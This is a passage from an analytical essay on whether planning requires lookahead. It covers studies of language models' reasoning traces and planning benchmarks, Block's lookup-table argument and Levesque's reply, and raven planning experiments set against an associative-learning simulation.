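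The swapped traces are good evidence that a trace can look like search without being search. A search through a different maze can't reveal the route through this one, so those models must have found their paths some other way. This doesn't show that every model does, because a model could compute the routes through these mazes internally, and not every problem can be solved that way. Kambhampati and colleagues also limit their claim. They accept that people may be able to follow parts of a trace as reasoning, but consider this accidental and no reason to trust the answer. They don't object to research on how the text helps the model.

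### Search trees from a board game

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, tested whether models act on the lines of play they write out. They ran a tournament of four-in-a-row, the game van Opheusden and colleagues had used to estimate how far ahead people look. They avoided chess and Go because models have seen so many of those games that they might play from memory. The tournament had 27 entrants, including a few models entered at two levels of reasoning effort. Each pair played four games, for a total of 1,404.

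Chen and colleagues analysed only the 14 entrants whose full reasoning traces they could read. The other 13, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, return only summaries. GPT-5 converted each of 9,696 traces into a tree of the first moves the player had considered, the opponent's replies, and so on. A person did the same by hand for 140 of the traces. The person's tree was identical to GPT-5's in 75% of these, and the longest line of moves had the same length in both trees in 98.6%.

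The trees were shallow. The longest line in a trace averaged 1.78 plies across the models, and individual models averaged from 1.00 to 3.48. Van Opheusden estimated four to six for people. A typical trace listed several first moves and gave the opponent's reply to some of them.

Models that wrote larger search trees won more games. The open model GPT-OSS-120B also won more at high reasoning effort than at medium. The network was the same, so the extra writing is the likely reason. Breadth helped, but among models that considered equally many first moves, those that looked further ahead did not win more often. The comparison included only 14 models, and their breadth and depth tended to rise together, so it can't rule out a modest benefit from depth.

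### Which rule predicts the moves

Chen and colleagues then fitted four rules to each model's moves. All four score a board by counting patterns of pieces, much as van Opheusden's program does.

| Rule | How it scores a first move |
|---|---|
| No tree | By the board right after the move, for every legal move |
| Myopic | By the board right after the move, only for moves in the trace |
| Full tree | By the ends of the lines in the trace, passed back on the assumption that each side picks its best continuation |
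| Discount | By a mixture of the myopic score and the values passed back, with a weight γ between 0 and 1 on the latter |

The myopic rule fitted better than the full-tree rule for all 13 models with enough data. When the two rules predicted different moves and one of them was right, the myopic rule was right 1,236 times and the full-tree rule 512 times. Van Opheusden and colleagues found the reverse for people playing the same game. The no-tree rule did worst, so the list of moves in a trace helps to predict the choice.

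The discount rule shows how little the later moves counted. In the example of moves a and b, it scores a at 5 − 15γ and b at 2 − γ, so it chooses b when γ is above about 0.21. The fitted γ was close to zero for every model. With a more general way of scoring boards, γ was zero for ten models and between 0.21 and 0.44 for the other three. Even a weight that small could change a choice when a reply is disastrous.

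The comparison may have been biased against the full-tree rule. A first move with no written replies keeps its initial score, while a move with replies takes the value of the worst one, so the rule tends to rate a move lower the more replies the trace includes. If a model writes most about the move it is inclined to play, the rule will tend to predict a different move. Chen and colleagues tested whether their method could tell the rules apart by simulating players that followed each one, and it could for 12 of the 13 models. But the simulated players followed the rules exactly, so the test wouldn't reveal this bias.

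The "myopic" rule is also slightly less shortsighted than its name suggests. It scores the board just before the opponent moves, and it can weight the opponent's threats more heavily than the player's own. With that weighting, a player will avoid leaving the opponent an open line of three even without working out the reply that completes it. Models that gave more weight to the opponent's threats won more often.

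### Deleting parts of the trace

A good fit doesn't show that the trace causes the move, since a model might choose a move first and then write a trace to match. Chen and colleagues therefore deleted parts of the traces of three models, had each model choose again using what was left, and counted how often the move changed.

| What they deleted | Turns in which the move changed, for the three models |
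|---|---|
| Only the paragraphs announcing the decision | 0.0% to 2.1% |
| Those, and everything about the chosen move | 32.0%, 38.8%, 60.2% |
| Those, and the longest discussion of another move | 1.2%, 0.0%, 0.4% |
| As in the second row, but restoring paragraphs that mention only first moves | 4.1%, 2.5%, 4.5% |
| As in the fourth row, but also restoring paragraphs that mention only the opponent's replies | 3.7%, 2.1%, 2.4% |

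The first three rows are the best evidence that these traces pass the dependence test. Deleting the discussion of the chosen move often changed the choice, while deleting a discussion of another move rarely did. But the models still played the same move in 40% to 68% of turns after everything they had written about it was deleted, so they could often find it without that text.

The last two rows show that a model doesn't need to reread the deeper lines when it makes its final choice. They are weaker evidence that those lines had no influence while the model was writing. A paragraph that mentions only the first move may be the verdict at the end of its discussion, such as a remark that the move is strong. If the model based that verdict on the lines it had just written, restoring the verdict restores what those lines contributed. The fitted rules add some evidence against this influence, because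 the full-tree rule should have predicted better if the verdicts had summed up the deeper lines.

Chen and colleagues suggest several reasons why models might not use their own lookahead. Transformers may be bad at passing values back through a tree scattered over a long text. Models may respond to obvious threats instead. Or they may have learned to give little weight to distant positions because they often misjudge them, which would make short-sightedness sensible.

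They acknowledge that they studied only one game, and that the models' search depths aren't strictly comparable with people's, because they read the models' trees from text, whereas van Opheusden and colleagues inferred people's trees from their moves. Leaving out the 13 closed entrants matters at least as much. The newest OpenAI model in the tournament was GPT-5, and even its traces weren't available. The study is good evidence that many open models write lookahead in this game without acting on it, but nobody knows whether the same is true of the strongest models now.

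### Whether agents need explicit lookahead

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* that language models that reason step by step are usually short-sighted. They call this reasoning *greedy* because it takes whatever looks best at each step. They say that coherent planning over many steps needs explicit lookahead, value backup, and *limited commitment*, which means choosing only the next action and then planning again.

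They tested this on questions that a model answers by following links through a network of facts. The network always contained a route to the answer, and the model was usually Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. One method took the best-looking link each time. Another, *beam search*, kept several of the best-looking routes. A third looked ahead along each link before choosing. As questions needed more links, the first two methods got worse quickly, while lookahead declined more slowly. All three did equally well when the researchers forced a correct first link, and all three failed when the researchers forced a link that looked good but didn't lead to the answer.

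They also prove that greedy choice can be arbitrarily bad. If a scoring rule prefers action a to action b, someone can design a world in which a leads to nothing and b leads to as large a reward as they like, so the greedy chooser gets nothing. Keeping more routes doesn't solve the problem, because the designer can add enough actions that score higher than b to crowd it out. In some of these worlds, looking one step ahead is enough to find the reward.

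The proof is sound but doesn't support much. The designer builds the world after seeing the scoring rule, and the rule needn't contain any information about the future. If the rule were a perfect heuristic, always taking the best-scoring action would be the best policy. The same trick defeats any fixed amount of lookahead, because the designer can put the reward one step beyond it. The proof also doesn't show that reasoning models are greedy, since a model can write down where an action leads before choosing it. Chen's experiments are better evidence for that claim.

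Limited commitment is the least convincing of the three requirements. The satisfiability planner settles every step of its plan before the first action, and replanning gains nothing if the world is predictable and the plan is correct. Replanning does help a system that makes mistakes, as language models do. Wang and colleagues built a method with all three features, using the same kind of tree search as AlphaZero. Llama 3.1 8B with this method often beat the larger GPT-4o reasoning step by step. This is evidence for the practical claim, but the models were about two years old by late 2026.

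### Planning scores since 2024

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) made the best-known case against planning by language models in an earlier paper, *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*. They argued that language models can neither make plans on their own nor check them. The models can suggest plans, which a separate program should verify. They reported that only about 12% of the plans GPT-4 wrote could be carried out and reached the goal.

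Kambhampati and colleagues concluded that the models were approximately retrieving plans they had seen, and their strongest evidence was the effect of renaming. In 2024, Claude 3 Opus solved 59.3% of 600 blocks-world problems but none in Mystery Blocksworld, a version where the same actions have misleading names such as "feast" and "attack". Names make no difference to a planner that uses the rules. The conclusion was fair for those models and also held for some later ones. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 solved 92% of ordinary problems and 18% of renamed ones. But models trained to write long traces did better, and one of them, QwQ-32B, typically wrote 15,000 to 20,000 tokens to solve a renamed problem.

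The most direct reply to the 2024 paper is *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025), which compares language models with planners. Its results now include a model from 2026. The study used 360 new tasks in eight domains from the 2023 planning competition. The language models had no tools, and a program checked every plan. One version of the tasks replaced all names with random strings.

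| System | Tasks solved, of 360 | Renamed tasks solved, of 360 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026) | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu, a 2023 competition winner | 234 | 234 |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA | 204 | 204 |
| GPT-4.1 (2025) | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

The planners had 30 minutes per task on one processor core, and usually needed seconds for the tasks they solved. The models used far more computing power. Gemini 3.1 Pro worked out from the structure alone that four of the renamed domains were familiar ones, such as Sokoban. In the other four, which it never identified, it solved only seven fewer tasks than before the renaming, which retrieval based on names can't explain.

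These scores overturn the claim that language models can't produce plans, but they don't show that the models search. In the blocks world, Gemini often used a crude version of the unstack-and-build rule, which needs no search. Following the rule through hundreds of steps requires accurate state tracking but not comparing alternative moves. Gemini did worse in Sokoban, where one push can make a puzzle unsolvable. It solved 15 of 45 tasks, while the planners solved 17 to 22.

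Sliding puzzles separate state tracking from search more clearly. The player slides numbered tiles into a single gap until they are in order. *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (Schepanowski and Ling, 2025) tested four models on 50 random three-by-three puzzles without tools. The best, GPT-5-Thinking, solved 30%, even with worked examples of a simple search in its prompt. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost track of the board, and its most common failure was making an illegal move. GPT-5-Thinking's success rate rose to 68% when it could resume failed attempts and was told the length of the shortest solution. Its solutions averaged 49 moves, when 21 would have been enough.

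Schepanowski and Ling also tested the models without requiring them to work out which moves were legal. At each turn, a model received the current board, its previous move and a list of legal moves to choose from. No model solved any puzzle this way, and GPT-5-Thinking returned to an earlier board every time. Schepanowski and Ling take this as evidence that the models can't plan. But each choice was a new request, so a model couldn't carry a plan from one move to the next. A model that replans before every move can go in circles unless its plans are always the shortest ones. The experiment therefore shows that the models weren't reliably finding shortest plans, but it isn't a good test of whether they could find and follow a longer plan.

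A year later, scores were much higher. Cheng and Ling (2026), in *Verifiable Efficiency Limits of Innate LLM Planning in Sliding Puzzles*, asked seven models for complete solutions to four-by-four puzzles, some with blocked cells, and allowed no tools or second attempts. These results date from October 2026:

| Model | Solved, shortest solution 10–40 moves | Solved with the fewest possible moves | Solved, shortest solution 50–60 moves |
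|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 26.7% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 100% | 24.0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 100% | 10.1% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 84.2% | 0.0% | 67.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.5% | 0.0% | 64.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 60.0% | 0.0% | 10.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.0% | 0.8% | 11.7% |

The middle column covers the easier puzzles. The three strongest models never made an illegal move, but their solutions became more wasteful as the puzzles got longer. On the hardest set, GPT-6 Astra used about 71 moves more than necessary on average, which is more than twice the minimum. A thorough search for the shortest plan wouldn't include those extra moves, but a search that stopped at the first solution might.

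The puzzles were also easier than ordinary sliding puzzles. Cheng and Ling used only boards that a player can solve by moving a tile closer to its place every time, so that they could be certain of the shortest solution. In ordinary sliding puzzles, a player often has to move tiles further away first, and a myopic chooser gets stuck in those positions. A player can still go wrong on the selected boards, because some moves that bring a tile closer lead to a dead end. But the perfect scores don't show how the models would do on random boards, and they aren't directly comparable with the 2025 results.

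Scores on other tasks vary widely. *From Pixels to BFS* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 solved 92 mazes presented as pictures at low reasoning effort and 15 with reasoning turned off. This is strong evidence that the reasoning produces the answers, though the paper argues that such scores don't imply visual planning. At medium effort, GPT-5.5 solved 96% of the mazes and Claude Opus 4.7 solved 29%. On the planning tasks in *MindTopo* (September 2026), a benchmark about knots, enclosures and connected regions, GPT-6 Astra averaged 49.8%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had beaten the competition planners, averaged 4.2%.

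All these benchmarks check the plan, not how the model found it. Corrêa and colleagues examined Gemini's reasoning to find its strategy in the blocks world, and they describe that text as the model's own tokens. But Chen and colleagues classed Gemini 2.5 Pro among the models that return only summaries of their reasoning, and Kambhampati and colleagues say that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all withhold their models' actual traces. Outside researchers can therefore verify every move of a plan by GPT-6 Astra but can't delete a branch of its reasoning to see whether the plan changes.

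## Judging planning by process or by capacity

Whether a correct plan shows that a system plans depends on what counts as planning. A *process criterion* requires that a certain kind of process produce the system's behaviour. A *capacity criterion* requires only that the system can do certain things across a range of situations, whatever goes on inside it. The lookahead requirement is a process criterion. Guez and colleagues applied a capacity criterion to their Sokoban agent.

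Suppose a sealed box returns a good route for every delivery anyone describes to it. By the capacity criterion, the box plans as long as the deliveries were varied enough, whatever is inside it. By the process criterion, the good routes are only evidence that it plans. If the box turns out to hold a clerk who copies routes from a ledger, someone who accepts the process criterion will no longer say that the box plans. Someone who accepts the capacity criterion will either still say that it does or test it on a delivery that may not be in the ledger.

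### A machine that looks up its replies

The philosopher Ned Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, argues that no capacity is enough. His target is the view that intelligence, meaning the possession of thought or reason, is the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says. He defines capacity generously, as what a system would do if its internal state were suitable, so a paralysed person still has it, and so does someone who prefers to act stupid. His argument runs as follows:

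1. English has a finite number of words, so there are finitely many conversations that people could type in an hour.
2. A large team with enough time could list all those in which one party always replies sensibly.
3. A simple machine could store the list. When someone types a sentence, it finds the conversations that begin with that sentence, picks one at random and types the next line. After the person's second sentence, it looks for conversations that begin with all three lines, and so on.
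4. This machine has the capacity to reply sensibly to anything anyone types for an hour.
5. The machine has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the team thought of every reply.
6. So the capacity to reply sensibly isn't sufficient for intelligence, and whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what produces it.

The argument doesn't depend on the test lasting an hour, since a longer test only needs a longer list. It doesn't depend on typing either. Block argues that an intelligent being could have senses that deliver only finitely many distinct inputs, so a robot could look up its movements in the same way.

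Most people who resist the argument resist step 5. Block supports this step with the example of a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. The man plays brilliantly without showing any skill at chess. In a footnote, Block adds that the machine is unintelligent because its processing is so elementary, not because its replies came from someone else. It would be just as unintelligent if the list had arisen by a cosmic accident.

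The argument also applies to planning. Suppose someone writes down a shortest plan for every pair of starting and goal arrangements of three blocks. The table has 13 × 13 = 169 entries, and a robot that looks up its task and carries out the listed plan never fails. With three blocks, it can do everything a planner can, but whoever filled in the table did the planning. By Block's standard, the robot that searched overnight does no more than this one when it acts, although it filled in its own table.

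Block's conclusion gives only limited support to the view that planning requires lookahead. He rules out one way of producing intelligent behaviour and doesn't say which others qualify. If Martians behaved like people but had a quite different psychology, he thinks it would be chauvinism to deny that they were intelligent. He also calls his device a string-searching machine, and one version of it follows a stored tree of conversations. So it does what Newell called knowledge search and still doesn't think, though it never works out where a reply would lead.

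### Why nobody could build the table

Block considers the objection that his machine is impossible. If there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of 20 words, a figure he chose arbitrarily, and a conversation contains 100 of them, the list has 10¹⁵⁰⁰ entries. He answers that the machine only has to be logically possible, because the view he is attacking is about what intelligence is. The philosopher Daniel Dennett suggested that the definition also require the system to avoid an exponential explosion of search. Block replies that this condition concerns what happens inside the system, so anyone who adds it has already accepted his conclusion.

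The computer scientist Hector Levesque thinks the impossibility matters much more in *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (2009). He was mainly answering John Searle, who had imagined himself replying to messages in Chinese by following a book, without understanding a word. Levesque replaces Chinese with arithmetic. Someone who can't add sits in a room, receives lists of twenty ten-digit numbers, and follows a book's instructions for what to write.

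Book A has a chapter for each possible first number, a section for each possible second number, and so on, with the sum printed at the end. Someone using it only looks up answers. But the book would need 10²⁰⁰ entries, and Levesque puts the number of atoms in the universe at about 10¹⁰⁰. A table of 10²⁰ entries, about the most anyone could build when he wrote, would have a one in 10¹⁸⁰ chance of containing a randomly chosen list. Book B is a pamphlet with the sums of single digits and instructions for working through the columns and carrying. Anyone who memorises it has learned to add. Levesque concludes that the only realistic way to get all the sums right is to take the numbers apart, work on the pieces and combine the results, and that any general procedure of this kind is addition, however roundabout.

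Twenty blocks have about 3.3 × 10²⁰ arrangements, so a table with a plan for every pair of start and goal would need about 10⁴¹ entries, too many for a robot of ordinary size to store. If such a robot keeps solving randomly chosen twenty-block problems, that is evidence that it exploits the structure of the problem.

In this reply, Levesque concedes that a person with Book A wouldn't be adding, so he accepts that whether someone is adding depends on the procedure they use. Correct answers are only evidence about that procedure. He also says that someone who had merely memorised every sum of two ten-digit numbers wouldn't know how to add. Success on a small task therefore proves little, and a problem with three blocks is far too small to be a test.

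Requiring compactness also rules out only the lookup table. It is hard to think of a compact procedure that gets every sum right without adding, but easy to think of one that solves planning problems without lookahead. The rule that unstacks the blocks and rebuilds the towers fits in a few lines and involves no prediction. A compact system's success would suggest search only in domains where no small, fast policy can exist, and the theorems about universal plans show that some domains are like that and others aren't.

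Block and Levesque can both be right. Block's machine helps clarify what planning is, even though no one will ever encounter such a machine. Levesque's arithmetic bears on whether an actual robot or animal plans, because it rules out the most damaging alternative explanation of a good performance.

### Four tests of the capacity

Someone who prefers the capacity criterion has to specify what a planner can do. Reasonable candidates are solving new problems, adjusting to a changed goal, finding a way around a blocked route, and allowing for later consequences.

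Imagine three robots that deliver parcels in an office building. One stores the plans of a hundred trips it has made. Another has a policy that it learned while every parcel went to the post room. The last has a map and searches it before each trip. The tests could be as follows:

| Test | Stored plans | Policy for one goal | Search with a map |
|---|---|---|---|
| *New problem*: the robot starts in a room where no earlier trip began | Fails | Passes if the policy covers that room | Passes |
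| *Changed goal*: parcels now go to the laboratory | Fails unless a stored trip ended there | Fails | Passes |
| *Blocked route*: someone locks a door on the usual way | Fails | Fails if every door was open during learning | Passes once the map shows the locked door |
| *Delayed consequence*: the robot has to collect a key now for a door it will reach later | Passes if the stored plan includes the key | Passes if it needed the key during learning | Passes if it searches far enough ahead |

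All three robots can allow for delayed consequences, which people often treat as the mark of planning. This ability separates them only when the consequence is also new, for instance if the key moves to another room. A changed goal is the best single test for telling the policy from the search, but a policy that takes the goal as an input could pass, and a robot that searches an out-of-date map will walk up to the locked door.

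A large enough table would pass all four tests. For a building with 50 rooms and 60 doors, each open or locked, it would need an entry for every combination of 2⁶⁰ door patterns, 50 starts and 50 goals. That is about 3 × 10²¹ entries, almost thirty times as many as Levesque thought anyone could store. The tests would therefore exclude Block's machine in practice even for a building this size, provided the examiner picks the cases at random and the robot hasn't seen them.

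### Ravens, stones and bottle caps

Planning is harder to judge in animals, because experimenters can run only a few tests and the animals usually need training first. Kabadayi and Osvath (2017), in *Ravens parallel great apes in flexible planning for tool-use and bartering*, tested five hand-raised ravens. Ravens don't habitually use tools, and nobody has seen them barter in the wild, so the researchers thought success would show general planning rather than an instinct like hiding food.

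The birds learned that a particular stone opened an apparatus with food inside, and that an experimenter would give them food in exchange for a bottle cap. They also had a chance to learn that certain other objects were useless. In the tool task, a raven then saw the baited apparatus when it had no stone. An hour later, in another place, it chose one object from a tray that held the stone and three useless objects. The apparatus came back after a delay. The bartering task worked the same way, except that in the first experiment the bird chose from three trays in a row.

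| Experiment | Time until the bird could use the object | Small treat also on the tray | Chose the stone | Chose the bottle cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 minutes | No | 50 of 56 | 143 of 144 |
| 2 | 17 hours | No | 17 of 18 | 24 of 24 |
| 3 | 15 minutes | Yes | 31 of 42 | 41 of 56 |
| 4 | Almost at once | Yes | 42 of 42 | 56 of 56 |

Choosing at random would have produced the right object 25% of the time in experiments 1 and 2, and 20% in experiments 3 and 4. The birds usually used what they had chosen, and in experiment 1 they exchanged about 78% of the caps they picked. One raven discovered how to open the apparatus without the stone, so the researchers left her out of the later tool experiments.

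Kabadayi and Osvath conclude that ravens plan as well as great apes. They rule out simpler explanations for two reasons. The birds chose the right object on all eight of their first trials, before they could have formed a habit of choosing it for later use. They also chose it more often in experiment 4 than in experiment 3, which suggests that they took the delay into account. If they had simply come to like the stone and the cap, the delay shouldn't have mattered.

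Both reasons are weaker than they appear. Before the first trials, the birds had been through training in which the stone or the cap led to food and the other objects didn't. The researchers also ran experiment 3 before experiment 2, so by experiment 4 the birds had earned more food with both objects. And in experiment 4, food followed every correct choice almost immediately, which would strengthen a habit faster.

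Lind (2018), in *What can associative learning do for planning?*, tested the simpler explanation by simulating it. His artificial animal stores two kinds of number. One is the value v of doing a certain thing with a certain object, and the other is the value w of the object or situation itself. Whenever the animal does something and a new situation follows, both numbers move a fifth of the way towards the worth of that new situation:

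- v becomes v + 0.2 × (u′ + w′ − v)
- w becomes w + 0.2 × (u′ + w′ − w)

Here u′ is the built-in value of what follows (6 for good food, 2 for the small treat and 0 for everything else), and w′ is its learned value. Suppose the animal hands over a cap and gets food. The value of facing the experimenter with a cap rises from 0 to 1.2. The next time the animal picks up a cap, it reaches a situation worth 1.2, so the cap itself becomes worth 0.24. After the ravens' 35 training exchanges, the value of picking up a cap is close to 6, three times that of the treat, if we ignore the small amount Lind subtracts for each action. The animal will now usually take the cap and leave the treat, although it has no representation of the food it will get later.

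Lind ran 500 simulated animals through the ravens' training and tests. They chose the right object far more often than chance, did somewhat worse when a treat was on the tray, and did almost perfectly in experiment 4. They also reproduced the lower scores of orangutans and bonobos in an earlier experiment by Nicholas Mulcahy and Josep Call, because the apes had less training. A version that stored only the values of actions failed and came to choose the treat, because food never immediately follows picking up a cap.

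The simulated animals did worse than the ravens with the stone, and their scores with the cap fell less than the ravens' did when the treat appeared. The real birds gave in to the treat in 15 of 56 trials. Lind also had to guess several settings, such as how many times the birds had tried the useless objects. A match with the overall pattern in five birds is weak evidence that ravens learn as his model does, and he claims only that nobody can rule it out. Stockholm University announced the work under the title *Great apes and ravens plan without thinking*, which goes well beyond his claim.

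### What the dispute was about

Both sides accepted what the ravens did. If planning were only making the right choices for a later occasion, Lind's simulation would have shown that associative learners plan, and nobody would have taken it as an objection. Osvath and Kabadayi came close to this definition in a 2018 reply to earlier critics. Lind quotes them as defining flexible planning as "making decisions about futures outside one's current sensory scope" in areas where the animal has no predisposition. He points out that his simulated animals meet this definition, although they can't simulate different outcomes.

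Both sides also made claims about process. In Lund University's announcement of the raven study, Osvath infers from the birds' success that they combine several abilities, including inhibition and different forms of memory. Lind contrasts animals that mentally simulate future scenarios with animals that have learned which actions are rewarded. Under a strict capacity criterion, this disagreement would be irrelevant to whether ravens plan.

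However, someone who holds the capacity criterion can reasonably reply that the experiments sampled a narrow range of situations, and that an animal with stored values would differ from one that knows what its actions lead to in situations nobody tried. Lind himself recommends tests that give no reward, so that the animal can't learn during the test, and that change the value of the outcome beforehand. For example, a raven could learn that the cap buys meat and the stone releases egg, and then eat its fill of meat somewhere else. Lind's simulated animal would go on choosing as before, because it stores one number for each object and no record of which food the object brings. A bird that knew which food each object brings should pick the stone. This kind of test exposed the difference between habits and goal-directed actions in rats.

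Most of the dispute is therefore about what else ravens can do, and more behavioural tests could settle it. Disagreement would remain only if ravens passed every such test and critics still denied that they plan. Those critics would need a reason unrelated to what the birds can do, and the lookup table is the only clear case where such a reason exists.

### A process that responds to consequences

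On a middle view, planning requires some process that is sensitive to the consequences of actions, and search is one of several such processes. This is too vague as it stands, because Lind's simulated animal and a rat with a habit are both sensitive to consequences, though slowly. If the experimenter stopped rewarding the simulated animal for the cap, the cap's value would fall, but the animal would change its behavior only after several disappointing exchanges.

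A sharper version requires that the system settle on several of its own actions in advance, using information about what they lead to, and that it would settle on different ones if that information changed. The parcel robot with a map meets this requirement, because marking a door as locked changes its route before it reaches the door. So do the partial-order planner and Satplan, whose plans depend on the descriptions of the actions. CHEF also meets it, since it predicted that the snow peas would get soggy in a dish it had never made. So does the leader of the rescue squad, who had only one plan for getting the driver out of the car but would have dropped it if he had pictured the lift hurting him. The ledger, the robot Herbert and Lind's animal all fail.

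This criterion is still about process, because a table with an entry for every possible change would give the right answers without using information about consequences. An examiner can nevertheless test it through behaviour by changing what one action leads to, letting the system learn of the change without trying the action, and checking whether the plan changes in the right way. If the system is too small to hold the table, a long run of successes is strong evidence that it has the required process.

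The sharper version leaves some borderline cases. Pengi predicts where a cube will stop but chooses only one action at a time. An animal might use information about consequences for two steps and then rely on habit. A definition that allows degrees of planning handles these cases better than one that must classify each as planning or not, but it means that "does it plan?" will sometimes have no yes-or-no answer.

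### A dilemma for the lookahead requirement

Defenders of the lookahead requirement can object that using information about where several actions lead is looking ahead. Whether they are right depends on how strictly they read their own conditions, and each condition causes problems whether read strictly or loosely.

| Condition | Read strictly, it excludes | Read loosely, it means | Which also admits |
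|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Partial-order planners, which never work out a sequence of states | Any use of information about what actions do | A robot that checks each step of a remembered plan |
| Comparison | CHEF's stir-fry and the squad leader's rescue | Picking one item out of several | Looking up a word in a dictionary |
| Timing | A traveller who chose the route two days earlier | Lookahead at any time, by anyone | A thermostat whose settings an engineer calculated |

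If planning requires search and lookahead in a strict sense, some of the best-known planning programs don't plan, and neither do some people. A loose reading of the requirement excludes almost nothing. Even Block's machine, which was supposed to be the clearest case of a system that does no thinking, meets it if finding a stored item counts as search.

The defender's best answer is that AI uses "planner" for a program that outputs plans. A calculator similarly outputs sums, and nobody expects facts about calculators to reveal how people do arithmetic. Planning as psychologists study it could be a particular mental activity that Satplan doesn't engage in. Scientists often discover that things that look alike work differently, and then reserve the name for one kind. Block makes the same point about "intelligence". On this view, excluding partial-order planners is a legitimate finding and doesn't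 count against the defender's position.

This argument is unconvincing because people don't always plan by stepping through possible futures and comparing them. A cook who decides that the shopping has to come before the baking, and that the pudding has to be out of the oven before the roast goes in, is doing what psychologists would call planning, even without picturing the afternoon in order or comparing schedules.

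The defender can still keep part of the requirement. The cook, the squad leader and the partial-order planner all use what they know about the results of actions to decide what to do before doing it. The defender can therefore keep the conditions of prediction and use, and treat stepping through states, comparing options and doing it all at the last moment as common ways of meeting them. This is the middle position. It leaves the original claim as a hypothesis that people usually plan by imagining one future after another, which may be true for some kinds of decision and false for others.
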